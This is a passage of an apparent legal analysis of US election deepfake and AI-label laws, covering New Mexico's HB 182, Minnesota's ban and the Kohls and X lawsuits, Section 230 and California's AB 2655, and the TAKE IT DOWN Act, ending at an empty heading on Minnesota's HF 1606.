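Label requirements that apply to any speaker are legally riskier, as New Mexico's HB 182 shows. The law requires the statement "This [image, video, or audio] has been manipulated or generated by artificial intelligence". In its *Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction and Supporting Memorandum* (2026), filed on August 11, the Babylon Bee argues that the law applies to almost any public communication that refers to a candidate. The Bee had posted a mock travel advertisement in which an AI version of David Thomson, a state supreme court justice on the November ballot, rules against the First and Second Amendments and "any other amendment that lets people do things". It refused to add the label and faced penalties of up to $1,000 per violation, capped at $20,000.

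The font rule in HB 182 is much gentler than California's because the label only has to be easily readable. The Bee objects mostly to the law's scope. It says the state need not prove that the speaker meant to mislead anyone or that a reasonable viewer would believe the media. The law also exempts media if the person shown has consented. A campaign can therefore publish a flattering fake of its own candidate without a label, while a critic who publishes a fake of the same candidate must add one. The Bee calls this viewpoint discrimination. The argument is weaker than the one against Montana's law because candidates don't always consent to flattering media, though they will rarely consent to ridicule.

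New Mexico's attorney general, Torrez (2025), considered in *Opinion No. 2025-09* whether the consent exception made the state's label requirement fail exacting scrutiny, and whether the law could require labels on satire. According to an unofficial summary, *NM 2025-09 2025-07-03* (2025), he thought the requirement and the exception were generally constitutional, but concluded that requiring labels on satire and parody violated the First Amendment.

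Ten days after The Bee filed its motion, the New Mexico State Ethics Commission, which enforces the law, promised in *Resolution No. 2026-12* (2026) not to enforce the label requirement except on paid advertisements meant to support or oppose a candidate or ballot question. It also read the statute as applying only once a person's spending exceeds $1,000. In effect, the commission turned a label requirement for any speaker into something close to AB 2355. The resolution does not exempt satire as such, so a group that paid to run a satirical attack could still need a label.

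Label requirements are hardest to defend when they cover only negative content, because even a tiny label then applies to only one side of a debate. MediaPost's *Montana Deepfake Law Likely Unconstitutional, Judge Rules* (2026) describes a law of this kind. Requiring labels on flattering fakes too would add little burden for paid campaign advertising, but everyone else would have to label a lot of harmless media.

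### What labels do to viewers

A state defending a label in court must also show that the label does some good. Experiments suggest that labels work, but rather indiscriminately.

In *Labeling AI-Generated Media Online* (2025), Wittenberg and colleagues tested labels in two experiments with a total of 7,579 Americans. Some labels described how the content was made, and others warned that it might mislead. Every label reduced belief in the claims that participants saw, but labels that only disclosed the use of AI had little effect on whether participants intended to engage with the posts. Clark and Lewandowsky's experiments with fake confessions also suggest that content can still influence people when they believe it less.

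Labels also make people doubt things that are true. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People Are Skeptical of Headlines Labeled as AI-Generated*, tested this with 4,976 people in the United States and Britain. Participants found headlines less accurate and were less willing to share them when they were labeled as AI-generated, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a person or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labeling a headline false. Participants seemed to assume that an AI had written the whole article without human involvement. The experiments used text, so the size of the effect may differ for video. A similar reaction to video would hurt a campaign that used AI to illustrate an accurate claim.

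In *Artificial Intelligence Disclaimers in Political Ads Backfire on Candidates*, Brennen and colleagues (2024) found that viewers rated the candidate behind a political ad as less trustworthy and less appealing when the ad carried an AI label. That penalty may be fair if the candidate has faked an opponent's speech, but it is harder to justify if the candidate has generated a picture of a bridge. It also gives every campaign a reason to avoid the label where it can.

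Labeling some fakes may make unlabeled ones more credible. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) tested this with fact-checking warnings in *The Implied Truth Effect*. Participants who saw no warnings would consider sharing 29.8% of false headlines. When the researchers put warnings on some false headlines, the figure fell to 16.1% for those headlines but rose to 36.2% for unmarked false headlines. Participants apparently took the missing warning as a sign that someone had checked the headline.

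Those warnings concerned accuracy, not AI, so the figures do not carry over directly to deepfakes. The mechanism is still worrying for clip (c), because its maker will ignore the law and voters who have learned to expect labels on fakes may find an unlabeled confession more convincing. The 6.4-point rise was less than half the 13.7-point fall, but the net effect depends on how many fakes carry labels. A disclosure law will probably put labels on honest campaigns' advertisements first and on anonymous forgeries last, if at all. Hidden watermarks, which some laws require, could identify some of those forgeries without relying on the person who posts them to add a label.

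The wording of a label affects both its usefulness and its legal risk. *What Label Should Be Applied to Content Produced by Generative AI?* (Epstein et al., 2023) asked people in five countries which content various terms described. Participants associated "AI generated" with the use of AI, whether or not the content was misleading, and "manipulated" with misleading content. AB 2355's wording is therefore closer to a neutral fact, which makes it easier to defend but tells voters little about whether to believe the advertisement. The word "manipulated", which California chose for satire and New Mexico uses for any AI media, gives a stronger warning but makes satirists label their own work as deceptive.

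## Which state laws are still enforceable

Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes makes no exception for labeled media, and people who break it can go to jail. Federal courts have refused to block it, but none has decided whether it is constitutional. Fortune (2026) correctly wrote that the law had so far survived a challenge by Elon Musk's company, but readers could easily mistake that for judicial approval.

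American courts do not review a statute until someone with standing sues. Standing requires a concrete injury that the defendant causes and a court order could fix. People who have not been prosecuted can meet this test if they plan to say something the law arguably forbids and face a credible threat of enforcement. A court can still deny a plaintiff with standing a preliminary injunction for reasons unrelated to the Constitution. Officials may enforce a law until a court blocks it, and most election deepfake laws remain in force because no court has blocked them.

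### What Minnesota forbids

Minnesota Statutes section 609.771, *Use of Deep Fake Technology to Influence Election*, makes it a crime to distribute a deepfake, or agree to distribute one, if the person shown did not consent and the distributor intends to injure a candidate or influence the result of an election. The distributor must also know that the item is a deepfake or recklessly disregard whether it is.

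This law defines a deepfake as a recording or image so realistic that a reasonable person would believe it. Its production must also have depended substantially on technical means, not on another person's skill at impersonation, so the law does not cover an impressionist's performance.

Minnesota's 2023 ban originally applied only in the 90 days before an election. Since July 2024, it has applied in the 90 days before a party's nominating convention and, for primaries and general elections, from the start of absentee voting. Absentee voting normally starts 46 days before an election, so the ban now covers about half as much of the final campaign as it did originally.

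A first offender normally faces at most 90 days in jail and a $1,000 fine. The maximum is 364 days and $3,000 if the offender intended to cause violence or bodily harm, and five years and $10,000 for a repeat offense within five years. A candidate for state or local office who is found guilty also forfeits the nomination or the office. Prosecutors, the attorney general, the person depicted and any candidate likely to be injured can ask a court to stop the distribution.

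Clip (c), the fake confession, would violate this law if its maker posted it in Minnesota two days before an election. A version of clip (b), the Biden robocall, would also violate it if aimed at Minnesota voters just before their primary. The law would not normally cover clip (d), the nudified photograph of a private person, because its maker is not trying to influence an election.

The law covers any attempt to influence the result, so it applies to flattering fakes as well as damaging ones. That makes it harder to challenge as viewpoint-based than California's AB 2839. But it exempts fakes made with consent, so it is open to the same objection The Babylon Bee makes to New Mexico's law.

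### Why Kohls and Franson lost

Christopher Kohls, who made the Harris parody (clip (a)), sued Minnesota on September 27, 2024, ten days after he sued California. Mary Franson, a Republican state representative who had reposted the video, joined him. Judge Laura Provinzino of the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota denied them a preliminary injunction in January 2025. Her *Order Denying Plaintiffs’ Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025) gives a different reason for each plaintiff.

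Kohls had put the word "PARODY" in the video's title, and its YouTube page disclosed significantly edited or digitally generated sound or visuals. Provinzino concluded that no reasonable person would mistake the labeled video for a real recording. The law therefore did not forbid it, so Kohls had no prosecution to fear and lacked standing.

The Eighth Circuit agreed on February 9, 2026. The Volokh Conspiracy's *No Preliminary Injunction in Challenge to Minnesota Election Deepfake Law* reproduces much of Chief Judge Steven Colloton's opinion. Kohls had also argued that the law would deter others from sharing his videos and so reduce his income. Colloton found no evidence of this, and users had reposted the Harris video more than 240,000 times.

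Franson did have standing because she had reposted the video from Musk's account, where nothing identified it as a parody. Minnesota argued that the script was too implausible to fool anyone even without a label. Provinzino disagreed, noting that Governor Newsom and Senator Amy Klobuchar had treated Musk's post as realistic. Franson's repost was therefore arguably criminal, even though Kohls had posted the same video lawfully. Videos often lose their titles when reposted, so the ban poses a greater risk to people who share satire than to those who create it.

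Franson lost her request for a preliminary injunction because she waited too long to make it. She voted for the law in May 2023 and did not ask for the injunction until October 2024, more than 16 months later. Preliminary injunctions are meant for urgent cases, and a long unexplained delay suggests that the case is not urgent. Franson replied that the legislature had amended the law in 2024 and that there were no federal elections in 2023. Colloton answered that the amendments had not changed the basic prohibition and that Minnesota had held state and local elections in 2023.

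Provinzino had also reasoned that Franson's injury was partly self-inflicted because she had voted for the law, but Colloton relied only on the delay. The voting argument seems less convincing. According to Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Ellison* (2024), a case page by the plaintiffs' lawyers, the provision sat between two others on sexual deepfakes, and legislators often accept parts of a bill they dislike.

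The plaintiffs had hoped for guidance from the appeals court on the First Amendment, but Colloton declined to discuss questions he did not need to decide. He added that the case could probably have moved toward a final ruling during the year of the appeal if the plaintiffs had not agreed to pause it.

### What remains of the Minnesota case

Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Petition for Rehearing En Banc* (2026) asked the full Eighth Circuit to reconsider the panel's decision. It argued that under *Susan B. Anthony List v. Driehaus* a plaintiff needs to show only that a law arguably forbids the planned speech, but the panel had decided that this law did not actually forbid it. The statute has no exception for parody, and the word "parody" appeared in the video's title but not in the video.

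The petition states the test correctly, and the panel probably should have applied it more explicitly. But doing so might not have helped Kohls, because Provinzino asked whether the law arguably covered his videos and found that it did not.

The Eighth Circuit denied rehearing. The case is now on hold in the district court for possible coordination with X Corp.'s challenge to the same law. According to Law360's *Minn. AG Says X Lacks Standing To Challenge Deepfake Law*, Attorney General Keith Ellison wants the judge to dismiss that challenge as well, arguing that X faces no credible threat of prosecution. If he succeeds, Franson may be the only plaintiff who can obtain a First Amendment ruling. Her delay does not prevent her from seeking a permanent injunction.

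Although Kohls lost, two federal courts have now read the law as excluding labeled parody, which makes a prosecution of him unlikely. But Minnesota's courts have final authority over what the statute means, and they could read it differently.

The law's prospects worsened in August 2026, when the Eighth Circuit applied strict scrutiny to Minnesota's ban on lies about voting and ruled against it. Provinzino will have to apply the same standard to this law. Stras also objected that the ban let a judge restrain people on a "reasonable basis to believe" they intended to violate it. An order issued just before an election would in effect be final, because the speech would no longer matter by the time a court had fully considered the case.

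Section 609.771 has a very similar provision, which allows an injunction against anyone the plaintiff reasonably believes is about to violate the statute. That provision now looks especially weak, and the criminal ban may well fail too, unless the state can show that deepfakes differ enough from other political lies.

### Orders that protect only the people who sued

If Franson wins, the state might still be able to enforce the law against everyone else. In *Trump v. CASA*, a 2025 case about the president's order on birthright citizenship, the Supreme Court held that federal courts probably lack the power to block a policy for everyone. They may give the plaintiffs complete relief but should generally go no further.

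*CASA* concerned a federal policy, but lower courts have applied it to state laws, including Montana's. The Eighth Circuit cited it when ordering an injunction for the Minnesota Voters Alliance and its members. The court also agreed that Missouri could not constitutionally require sex offenders to post yard signs at Halloween, but it rejected the trial court's injunction because of *CASA* (Bloomberg Law, *Halloween Sign Mandate for Sex Offenders Deemed Unconstitutional*, 2026).

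The table lists the main rulings on election deepfake laws and the ruling on Minnesota's ban on lies about voting, which applies whether or not the speaker used AI.

| Law | Court and date | Result and main ground | Who is protected | Appeal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California AB 2839 (ban) | Eastern District of California, August 29, 2025 | Permanent injunction: viewpoint discrimination | Kohls, The Babylon Bee and Kelly Chang Rickert | None on this law |
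| California AB 2655 (takedown law) | Eastern District of California, August 2025 | Injunction: conflict with Section 230 | X and Rumble | Pending in the Ninth Circuit |
| Hawaii Act 191 (disclosure law) | District of Hawaii, January 30, 2026 | Permanent injunction: content-based and not narrowly tailored | At least the plaintiffs, The Babylon Bee and Dawn O'Brien | None |
| Minnesota section 609.771 (ban) | District of Minnesota, January 10, 2025; Eighth Circuit, February 9, 2026 | Injunction denied: no standing (Kohls) and delay (Franson) | Nobody | Finished; the case is back in the district court |
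| Minnesota section 211B.075 (lies about voting) | Eighth Circuit, August 20, 2026 | Preliminary injunction ordered: not narrowly tailored | Minnesota Voters Alliance and its members | Sent back to the district court |
| Montana SB 25 (disclosure law) | District of Montana, September 16, 2026 | Preliminary injunction: viewpoint discrimination | Accountability in State Government and Dan Bartel | None listed in September 2026 |

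The different results in Minnesota and Montana are weak evidence of which law is better. According to dates listed by AI Challenge Watch, the Montana committee sued a week after the state's letter about its investigation, so the committee could point to a real threat and had not delayed. Nobody in Minnesota had investigated or threatened Kohls or Franson.

These rulings give limited protection to people outside the lawsuits. Other judges may find Judge Mendez's reasoning persuasive, but a district court's decision does not bind them. An order against state officials also does not stop a private person from suing under AB 2839. Such a claim would probably fail because the defendant could raise the same constitutional objections, but the defendant might have to pay a lawyer to do so.

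An appeals court ruling affects more people than its injunction covers, because federal district judges throughout the circuit must follow its reasoning. A second plaintiff should therefore win quickly. The Eighth Circuit's decision on lies about voting thus matters to Minnesotans outside the Alliance, even though the injunction doesn't cover them.

Some laws remain enforceable because the lawsuits did not cover them. California can still enforce AB 2355, its label requirement for campaign committees. Hawaii's July 2026 law on ads that use deepfakes without the subject's consent is separate from the statute Judge Park struck down. New Mexico's HB 182 is under challenge.

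### The federal campaign against state AI laws

The federal government also opposes some state AI laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to create an AI Litigation Task Force. Barnes & Thornburg's *DOJ intervenes in lawsuit challenging Colorado's algorithmic discrimination law* quotes the order as making it the task force's "sole responsibility" to challenge state AI laws that conflict with the administration's policy. The task force may argue that a state law interferes with interstate commerce, that federal law preempts (overrides) it, or that it is unlawful on other grounds.

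The order did not cancel any state law, because a president cannot do that alone. That requires a federal statute that preempts the state law, an agency rule that does so under powers Congress has granted, or a court ruling against the state. The order directed officials to draft a preemption proposal for Congress that exempts state child safety laws. It did not require a similar exemption for election deepfake laws.

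The Justice Department first intervened on April 24, 2026, in a lawsuit by Musk's AI company, xAI, against Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Jenner & Block's *DOJ joins xAI in lawsuit challenging Colorado AI Act* notes that the department's press statement did not mention the task force, so the task force may not have been responsible for the intervention.

The Justice Department next targeted a deepfake law, filing a statement of interest on August 18 in xAI's lawsuit against HF 1606, Minnesota's law on nudification tools. According to The Next Web's *The Justice Department is backing xAI against Minnesota’s nudify ban* (2026), the department said that the federal government shares Minnesota's aim of fighting sexual abuse imagery, but that the law goes further than federal law and could slow the AI industry. It cited executive orders that call for one national standard instead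 of "50 discordant state ones". The department did not ask the judge to grant the injunction xAI sought. In October a federal appeals court temporarily blocked the law, according to MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026).

The federal campaign can therefore reach deepfake laws, but neither filing concerned an election law. Both supported an AI company against a state that had imposed duties on AI companies. Most election deepfake laws regulate the people who publish the media, so they interfere less with the administration's stated goal of helping the industry. Private plaintiffs have also been winning First Amendment challenges to several of these laws without federal help. For now, laws regulating AI tools seem to be at greater risk from the Justice Department than bans or disclosure laws for election campaigns.

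Congress could change which state laws are enforceable. In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would preempt some state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that House Democrats rejected it within hours. GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026) says the preemption would cover state laws "related to AI development". On a natural reading, that phrase does not include a law against posting a fake confession, but it might include one requiring a model provider to redesign its image generator.

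Stan (2026), in *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*, reports that the White House was negotiating a different bargain that month, offering to support several federal online safety bills in return for preemption of state AI laws. One of those bills, the NO FAKES Act, would give people a federal right to control digital replicas of their voice and likeness. Under such a deal, a candidate might lose some state protection against deepfakes but gain a federal claim against whoever made the fake. That claim would face the same First Amendment limits as a state law.

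Dozens of AI bills were before Congress in mid-September, according to *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch* (Bullis, 2026). McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found lawmakers more willing to regulate AI development but did not expect quick action. A pending bill does not suspend a state law, so a campaign that publishes a deepfake in Minnesota still risks prosecution.

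## What the law can require of platforms

The maker of clip (c), the fake confession, may be anonymous or live abroad, but the platform that shows it to voters is usually a company that a state can find and sue. That makes takedown laws attractive to legislators. California passed one for election deepfakes, but a federal judge blocked it because Section 230 preempted it, without deciding whether it violated the First Amendment. Congress passed another for intimate images, and platforms have had to comply since May 2026.

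### How Section 230 works

Congress enacted Section 230 in 1996. Its main rule, in the U.S. Code's *Protection for private blocking and screening of offensive material*, bars courts from treating a provider or user of an "interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. A defendant must meet three conditions to receive this protection.

To claim immunity under Section 230, the defendant must provide or use an "interactive computer service." The definition covers any service that lets multiple users connect to a server, so X, YouTube and a small discussion forum all qualify. In *Barrett v. Rosenthal* (2006), the California Supreme Court held that a woman who had reposted another person's article was immune from a defamation suit as a user of such a service. Someone who reposts a deepfake unchanged may therefore have a defense under Section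 230 as well as under the First Amendment.

The content must also come from someone else. A service has no protection for content that it is responsible for creating or developing, even "in part". Storing and playing a video does not make YouTube responsible for creating it, but YouTube is responsible for a caption that its own staff write. It is much less clear whether an AI company can claim protection for images that its software generates.

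Finally, the claim must treat the defendant as a publisher. Courts apply this to claims over decisions to post, keep or remove content. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), an anonymous user posted advertisements for T-shirts that joked about the Oklahoma City bombing and gave Kenneth Zeran's telephone number. Zeran, who received a flood of threats, complained to AOL and later sued over its delay in removing the posts. The Fourth Circuit ruled against him, reasoning that if a complaint created liability, services would remove lawful posts whenever somebody complained.

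Claims about a company's own conduct can still go ahead. In March 2026 a state court refused to dismiss a suit accusing TikTok of running an illegal money transmission scheme through its livestreaming feature (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Ellison defeats motion to dismiss in lawsuit against TikTok*, 2026).

A separate clause protects services that voluntarily and in good faith remove material they consider objectionable. A platform is therefore usually safe from lawsuits whether it leaves a deepfake up or takes it down.

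Section 230 does not override every kind of law. Apart from exceptions for sex trafficking and communications privacy, the position is as follows.

| Kind of law | Effect of Section 230 | Deepfake example |
|---|---|---|
| State law, civil or criminal | Overrides it where the two are inconsistent | California's AB 2655 |
| Federal criminal law | None | The criminal part of the TAKE IT DOWN Act |
| Intellectual property law | None, but courts disagree about whether this includes state law | A candidate's claim to own their voice |
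| Federal civil law | Applies unless Congress has provided otherwise | The removal duty in the TAKE IT DOWN Act |

Courts disagree about whether Section 230's exception for intellectual property covers state law claims. This could become important for deepfakes, since some states give people a property right in their face and voice. The Ninth Circuit, in *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), held that the exception covers only federal intellectual property. The Third Circuit, in *Hepp v. Facebook* (2021), let a newscaster sue under Pennsylvania law over the use of her photograph in a dating advertisement. A candidate with a similar claim against a platform would have a better chance in the Third Circuit than in the Ninth.

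### California's AB 2655

Newsom signed AB 2655 on the same day as AB 2839. It applied to platforms with more than one million users in California. Starting 120 days before an election, these platforms had to remove a materially deceptive fake of a candidate within 72 hours of a report, and at other times they had to label such content, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Signed Defending Democracy from Deepfake Deception Act of 2024 (AB 2655)*. They had to use "state-of-the-art techniques" to identify the content they labeled, according to GreenInfo's *California Statutes § 20514*.

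Berman (2024), a member of the State Assembly who co-authored the bill, cited the case of Cara Hunter, who ran for the Northern Ireland Assembly in 2022. An explicit video that appeared to show her having sex, which Berman describes as AI-generated, spread widely during the campaign. She won, but later called that time the most horrific and stressful of her life.

The 72-hour deadline was too long for clip (c). If the video appears on the Sunday before a Tuesday election and a viewer reports it at once, the platform has until Wednesday to remove it. AB 2655 would have worked better against fakes that appear weeks earlier, when candidates also have more time to answer them. The law exempted satire and parody, which should have protected clip (a), the Harris parody. But a platform that received a report about an untitled copy would have had to decide within three days whether the exemption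 applied.

Kohls, The Babylon Bee, Rickert, X and Rumble challenged California's anti-deepfake law. California replied that the deepfakes it covered were unprotected lies that caused "specific tangible harms" (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*). This argument addressed the First Amendment claim but did not help California with Section 230, which makes no general exception for false or harmful posts.

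Judge Mendez ruled from the bench on August 5, 2025 that Section 230 preempted the law. He declined to save any part of it because "the entire statute is preempted" (quoted in Daily Journal, *Federal judge strikes down California deepfake law*, 2025). The removal duty is an easy case under *Zeran* because it made a platform liable for leaving up a user's post after a complaint. The labeling duty is a little harder because the platform could have kept the post and added its own words, but that duty still arose only because of what a user had posted.

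Mendez then told the parties to discuss the constitutional claims, and they reached an agreement. In the *Stipulation and Order Regarding AB 2655 Enforcement* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), the state promised not to enforce any of AB 2655 against any provider of an interactive computer service, such as Facebook, Instagram and YouTube. Because that left nobody to enforce the law against, Mendez did not need to decide whether it violated the First Amendment or was too vague. Courts generally avoid constitutional questions when a statute settles the case.

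The agreement therefore protects many more companies than the injunction, which covers X and Rumble. It also helped the other plaintiffs, because Kohls posts on YouTube, which had not sued. But it is temporary and ends if an appeals court vacates the judgment on AB 2655. Mendez may then have to decide the First Amendment question.

In a brief for the platforms' side in California's appeal to the Ninth Circuit, Cahill Gordon & Reindel (2026) argue that claims under a state statute have no general exemption from Section 230. They also argue that immunity does not depend on whether a law makes platforms monitor content, and that AB 2655 does make them monitor it in any case.

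California's best argument is probably that AB 2655 didn't require platforms to monitor posts, because they had to act only after a report. In *HomeAway v. City of Santa Monica* (2019), the Ninth Circuit upheld a rule against processing bookings for unlicensed vacation rentals, partly because websites could comply without monitoring what hosts posted. But that rule left the listings alone, while AB 2655 required platforms to remove certain posts. The Ninth Circuit would have to extend *HomeAway* considerably to rule for the state.

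### X Corp. v. Ellison

X also challenged Minnesota's ban on election deepfakes, arguing that it violated the Constitution and that Section 230 preempted it. In July 2025 Judge Provinzino put the constitutional claims on hold until the Eighth Circuit ruled in Kohls's case. She let the Section 230 claim proceed and invited both sides to seek a ruling on it within 30 days, according to internetcases' *Court gives X opportunity to raise Section 230 claim in deepfake case* (2025). X accepted the invitation in August.

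On December 2, Provinzino rejected the claim because X lacked standing. Minnesota's ban applies only to people who intend to injure a candidate or influence an election. MediaPost's *Judge Narrows Musk's Challenge To Minnesota Deep Fake Law* reports that X's lawyer admitted the company's papers did not show it had ever acted with such an intent. In those papers, X described itself as "agnostic about a user's motivation" and as leaving most corrections to users. *Too Many Courts Are Letting States Take Wrecking Balls to the Internet* (Goldman, 2025) quotes Provinzino's order, in which she also found nothing to show that X had ever received a report of a deepfake through its own technology.

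The ruling did not decide X's First Amendment claim, which Ellison also wants the judge to dismiss.

The judges in the California and Minnesota cases did not disagree about Section 230, despite their apparently contradictory rulings, because Judge Provinzino never decided whether it preempts Minnesota's law. The statutes differ in whom they regulate. California's AB 2655 required large platforms to act once they received a report, whatever they knew or intended. X plainly had to comply, so it plainly had standing to sue. Minnesota's law applies to anyone who spreads a deepfake with a guilty state of mind, which a platform that ignores its users' motives will seldom have.

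X's weak position on standing suggests that the law poses little practical risk to it. That could change if a Minnesota prosecutor told the company that a specific video was fake and later charged it over that video. X could then raise Section 230 as a defense, which should succeed if a user made and posted the video. Section 230's exception for criminal law would not help the prosecutor, because it covers only federal crimes.

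### Moody v. NetChoice and the platform's own speech

Even without Section 230, a platform could object that a takedown law interferes with its own speech. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) is the main authority for that argument, although it concerned laws with the opposite aim. Texas had barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint, and Florida had barred platforms from banning political candidates. The Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan, writing for a majority, explained how the First Amendment applies to feeds such as Facebook's.

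Kagan compared a platform to a newspaper editor. A platform that removes some posts, labels others and ranks the rest produces its own selection, even though other people wrote the posts. Texas wanted to correct what it saw as bias in that selection. Kagan wrote that a state may not interfere with private speakers to achieve its own idea of a balanced debate. Three justices, in an opinion by Samuel Alito, called this part of the decision nonbinding. The majority did not decide how the First Amendment applies to a feed that only follows users' behavior and applies no content standards.

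A law that forbids removal, like Texas's, could make a platform defend in court its decision to remove a deepfake attacking a politician. Under Kagan's reasoning, a platform may exclude such videos even if a legislature thinks doing so is unfair.

A law that forces removal changes the selection too, so the same reasoning should give platforms some protection against it. How much depends on what the state wants removed. A newspaper has no right to publish a deliberate libel, and a platform would have little basis for keeping clip (c) up after a court had found it defamatory. AB 2655 required platforms to remove a much wider range of content without any such finding. Its labeling requirement also compelled speech, because it made a platform say in its own voice that a user's post was fake.

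AI for Lawyers' *X Corp. Takes On Minnesota* notes that X makes this argument about editorial discretion in its Minnesota suit. The argument fits awkwardly with X's claim that it mostly leaves deepfakes to its users, because a feed is harder to describe as an editorial product when the platform moderates it less.

*Moody* may also weaken Section 230. *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024) concerned a ten-year-old girl who died after TikTok's algorithm recommended a video of a choking challenge to her. The Third Circuit reasoned that if a platform's recommendations are its own speech, as *Moody* suggests, Section 230 does not cover them, because it protects only against liability for other people's content. Other appeals courts have generally applied Section 230 to recommendations. If more of them adopted the Third Circuit's view, a state could try to regulate how platforms promote deepfakes, but the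 First Amendment would still apply.

### The TAKE IT DOWN Act

The House passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act by 409 votes to 2 and the Senate by unanimous consent, according to NAAG's *Congress's Attempt to Criminalize Nonconsensual Intimate Imagery*. The Act has two main parts, one that applies to people who publish intimate images and one that applies to platforms.

The criminal part of U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers both genuine intimate images and "digital forgeries". It defines a digital forgery as an intimate image of an identifiable person, made or altered with software, that a reasonable person could not distinguish from a genuine one. For a forgery of an adult, prosecutors must prove that the defendant knowingly published it without consent and either intended or caused harm. The image must not show anything the person voluntarily exposed in public or commercially, and must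 not be a matter of public concern. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the image shows a minor. The maker of clip (d), the nudified photograph, commits this crime by posting it online to humiliate the person shown.

Platforms must give victims, or people authorized to act for them, a way to request removal. A valid request is in writing and contains a signature, contact details, enough information to find the image, and a brief statement that the victim believes in good faith that the image is not consensual. The platform then has 48 hours to remove the image and make reasonable efforts to find known identical copies. A cropped or recolored version is not identical, so the victim may have to send another request.

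The Act applies to websites and apps that serve the public and mainly offer a forum for users' content, and to sites that publish non-consensual intimate images in the regular course of business. It does not apply to providers of email or internet access. Its definition of an intimate image comes from a 2022 federal statute, under which the image must show certain exposed body parts, sexual fluids or sexually explicit conduct. A fake picture of someone in a bikini does not meet this definition, even if it is humiliating.

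The removal duty is better read as covering deepfakes, because the Act defines a digital forgery as a kind of intimate visual depiction, but there is some doubt. Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) points out that the criminal part distinguishes "intimate visual depictions" from "digital forgeries", while the removal part mentions only the former. A platform could argue that Congress left forgeries out on purpose.

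The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duty, even against nonprofits that it cannot normally regulate. Victims cannot sue a platform under this part of the Act. Enforcement began on May 19, 2026, when the agency opened a website for complaints. The week before, the FTC (2026) wrote to 15 companies, including Meta, Alphabet, TikTok, Snapchat and X, to remind them of the deadline.

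The FTC (2026) first acted against apparent violators within days, warning 12 companies that offer nudification tools that they seemed to have no process for removal requests and that each violation could cost up to $53,088. In June the Justice Department seized websites that had published deepfake nudes of famous women (TechSpot, *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women*, 2026). In September the FTC published *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026), a guide for victims whose requests go unanswered. The FTC does not appear to have sued a platform under the Act yet, and no platform seems to have challenged the removal duty in court.

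### Whether takedown requests remove lawful speech

Critics object that the Act gives platforms much more reason to remove an image than to keep it. A platform risks a large penalty if it wrongly leaves an image up, but the Act protects it from liability if it wrongly removes one in good faith because the publication appeared unlawful. The law firm Latham & Watkins expects this to encourage somewhat aggressive removal. Greeno (2025) argues that ambiguous wording and narrow exceptions add to the risk of wrongful removal, and proposes amendments to help the Act survive a constitutional challenge.

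The text supports part of this objection. The exception for matters of public concern appears in the criminal part but not in the removal part. Publishing a news photograph of guards abusing naked prisoners should not be a crime, but the removal provisions contain no exception for it. The Act also gives the person who posted an image no way to contest its removal. Federal copyright law, which has a similar takedown system, lets users send a counter-notice and requires the platform to restore the material in some circumstances.

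Supporters reply that the duty is narrow. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025), a memorandum urging Congress to pass the bill, argues that the bill is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. State court decisions offer some support for its criminal provisions. The Congressional Research Service counts six states, including Minnesota and Texas, whose highest courts have upheld laws against non-consensual intimate images, most of them under strict scrutiny. But those laws did not include a takedown duty, so the decisions do not settle whether the federal one is constitutional.

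The reply is convincing for clip (d). A moderator can see whether a picture shows a naked person, and only the person shown or their representative may ask for its removal. Under AB 2655, by contrast, any California resident could report a post, and the platform had to judge whether a political video was deceptive. Supporters of one candidate could have reported every damaging video of that candidate as fake.

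Wrongful removals will still happen, because 48 hours is not long for a small website to check a stranger's claim to be the person in a picture. Congress could reduce the problem without weakening the Act much by adding the public concern exception to the removal provisions and giving users a right of reply after removal. The image could stay down during the dispute, so a victim would lose little. Over-removal is also difficult to measure because the Act does not require platforms to publish figures on requests and removals, a requirement Congress could add.

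### Why Congress can do what California could not

Section 230 is an ordinary federal statute. It overrides conflicting state laws under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, but Congress can amend it or add exceptions, as it did in 2018 for sex trafficking.

The TAKE IT DOWN Act does not specify how it relates to Section 230. Section 230 has never limited federal criminal law, so the omission does not affect the Act's criminal provisions. For the removal duty, the Congressional Research Service expects that a platform might claim that it is still immune, and that the FTC might answer that the Act implicitly repealed the immunity for this purpose. Courts are reluctant to find implied repeals, but almost every platform the Act covers is an interactive computer service, so keeping the immunity would leave the removal duty with almost no effect. A court will probably treat the later and more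 specific statute as an exception to Section 230.

Congress could use the same power to pass a national version of AB 2655. Section 230 would no longer be an obstacle, but the First Amendment binds Congress and California equally. A court would have to decide the question Mendez left open, and the government would have to justify requiring platforms to remove political videos based on a complaint, before any judge has found them false.

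## Whether the maker of the tool can be held liable

The TAKE IT DOWN Act mostly applies after someone has published an intimate image. By then the person in clip (d), the nudified photograph, has lost control of the image. In 2026 Minnesota tried to stop software from producing such images at all with HF 1606, which makes the software's owner responsible for what users do with it. Elon Musk's xAI, whose image generator Grok Imagine can edit photographs of real people, sued to block the law. The case has become the main First Amendment test of a law that regulates the tool.

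### What HF 1606 forbids

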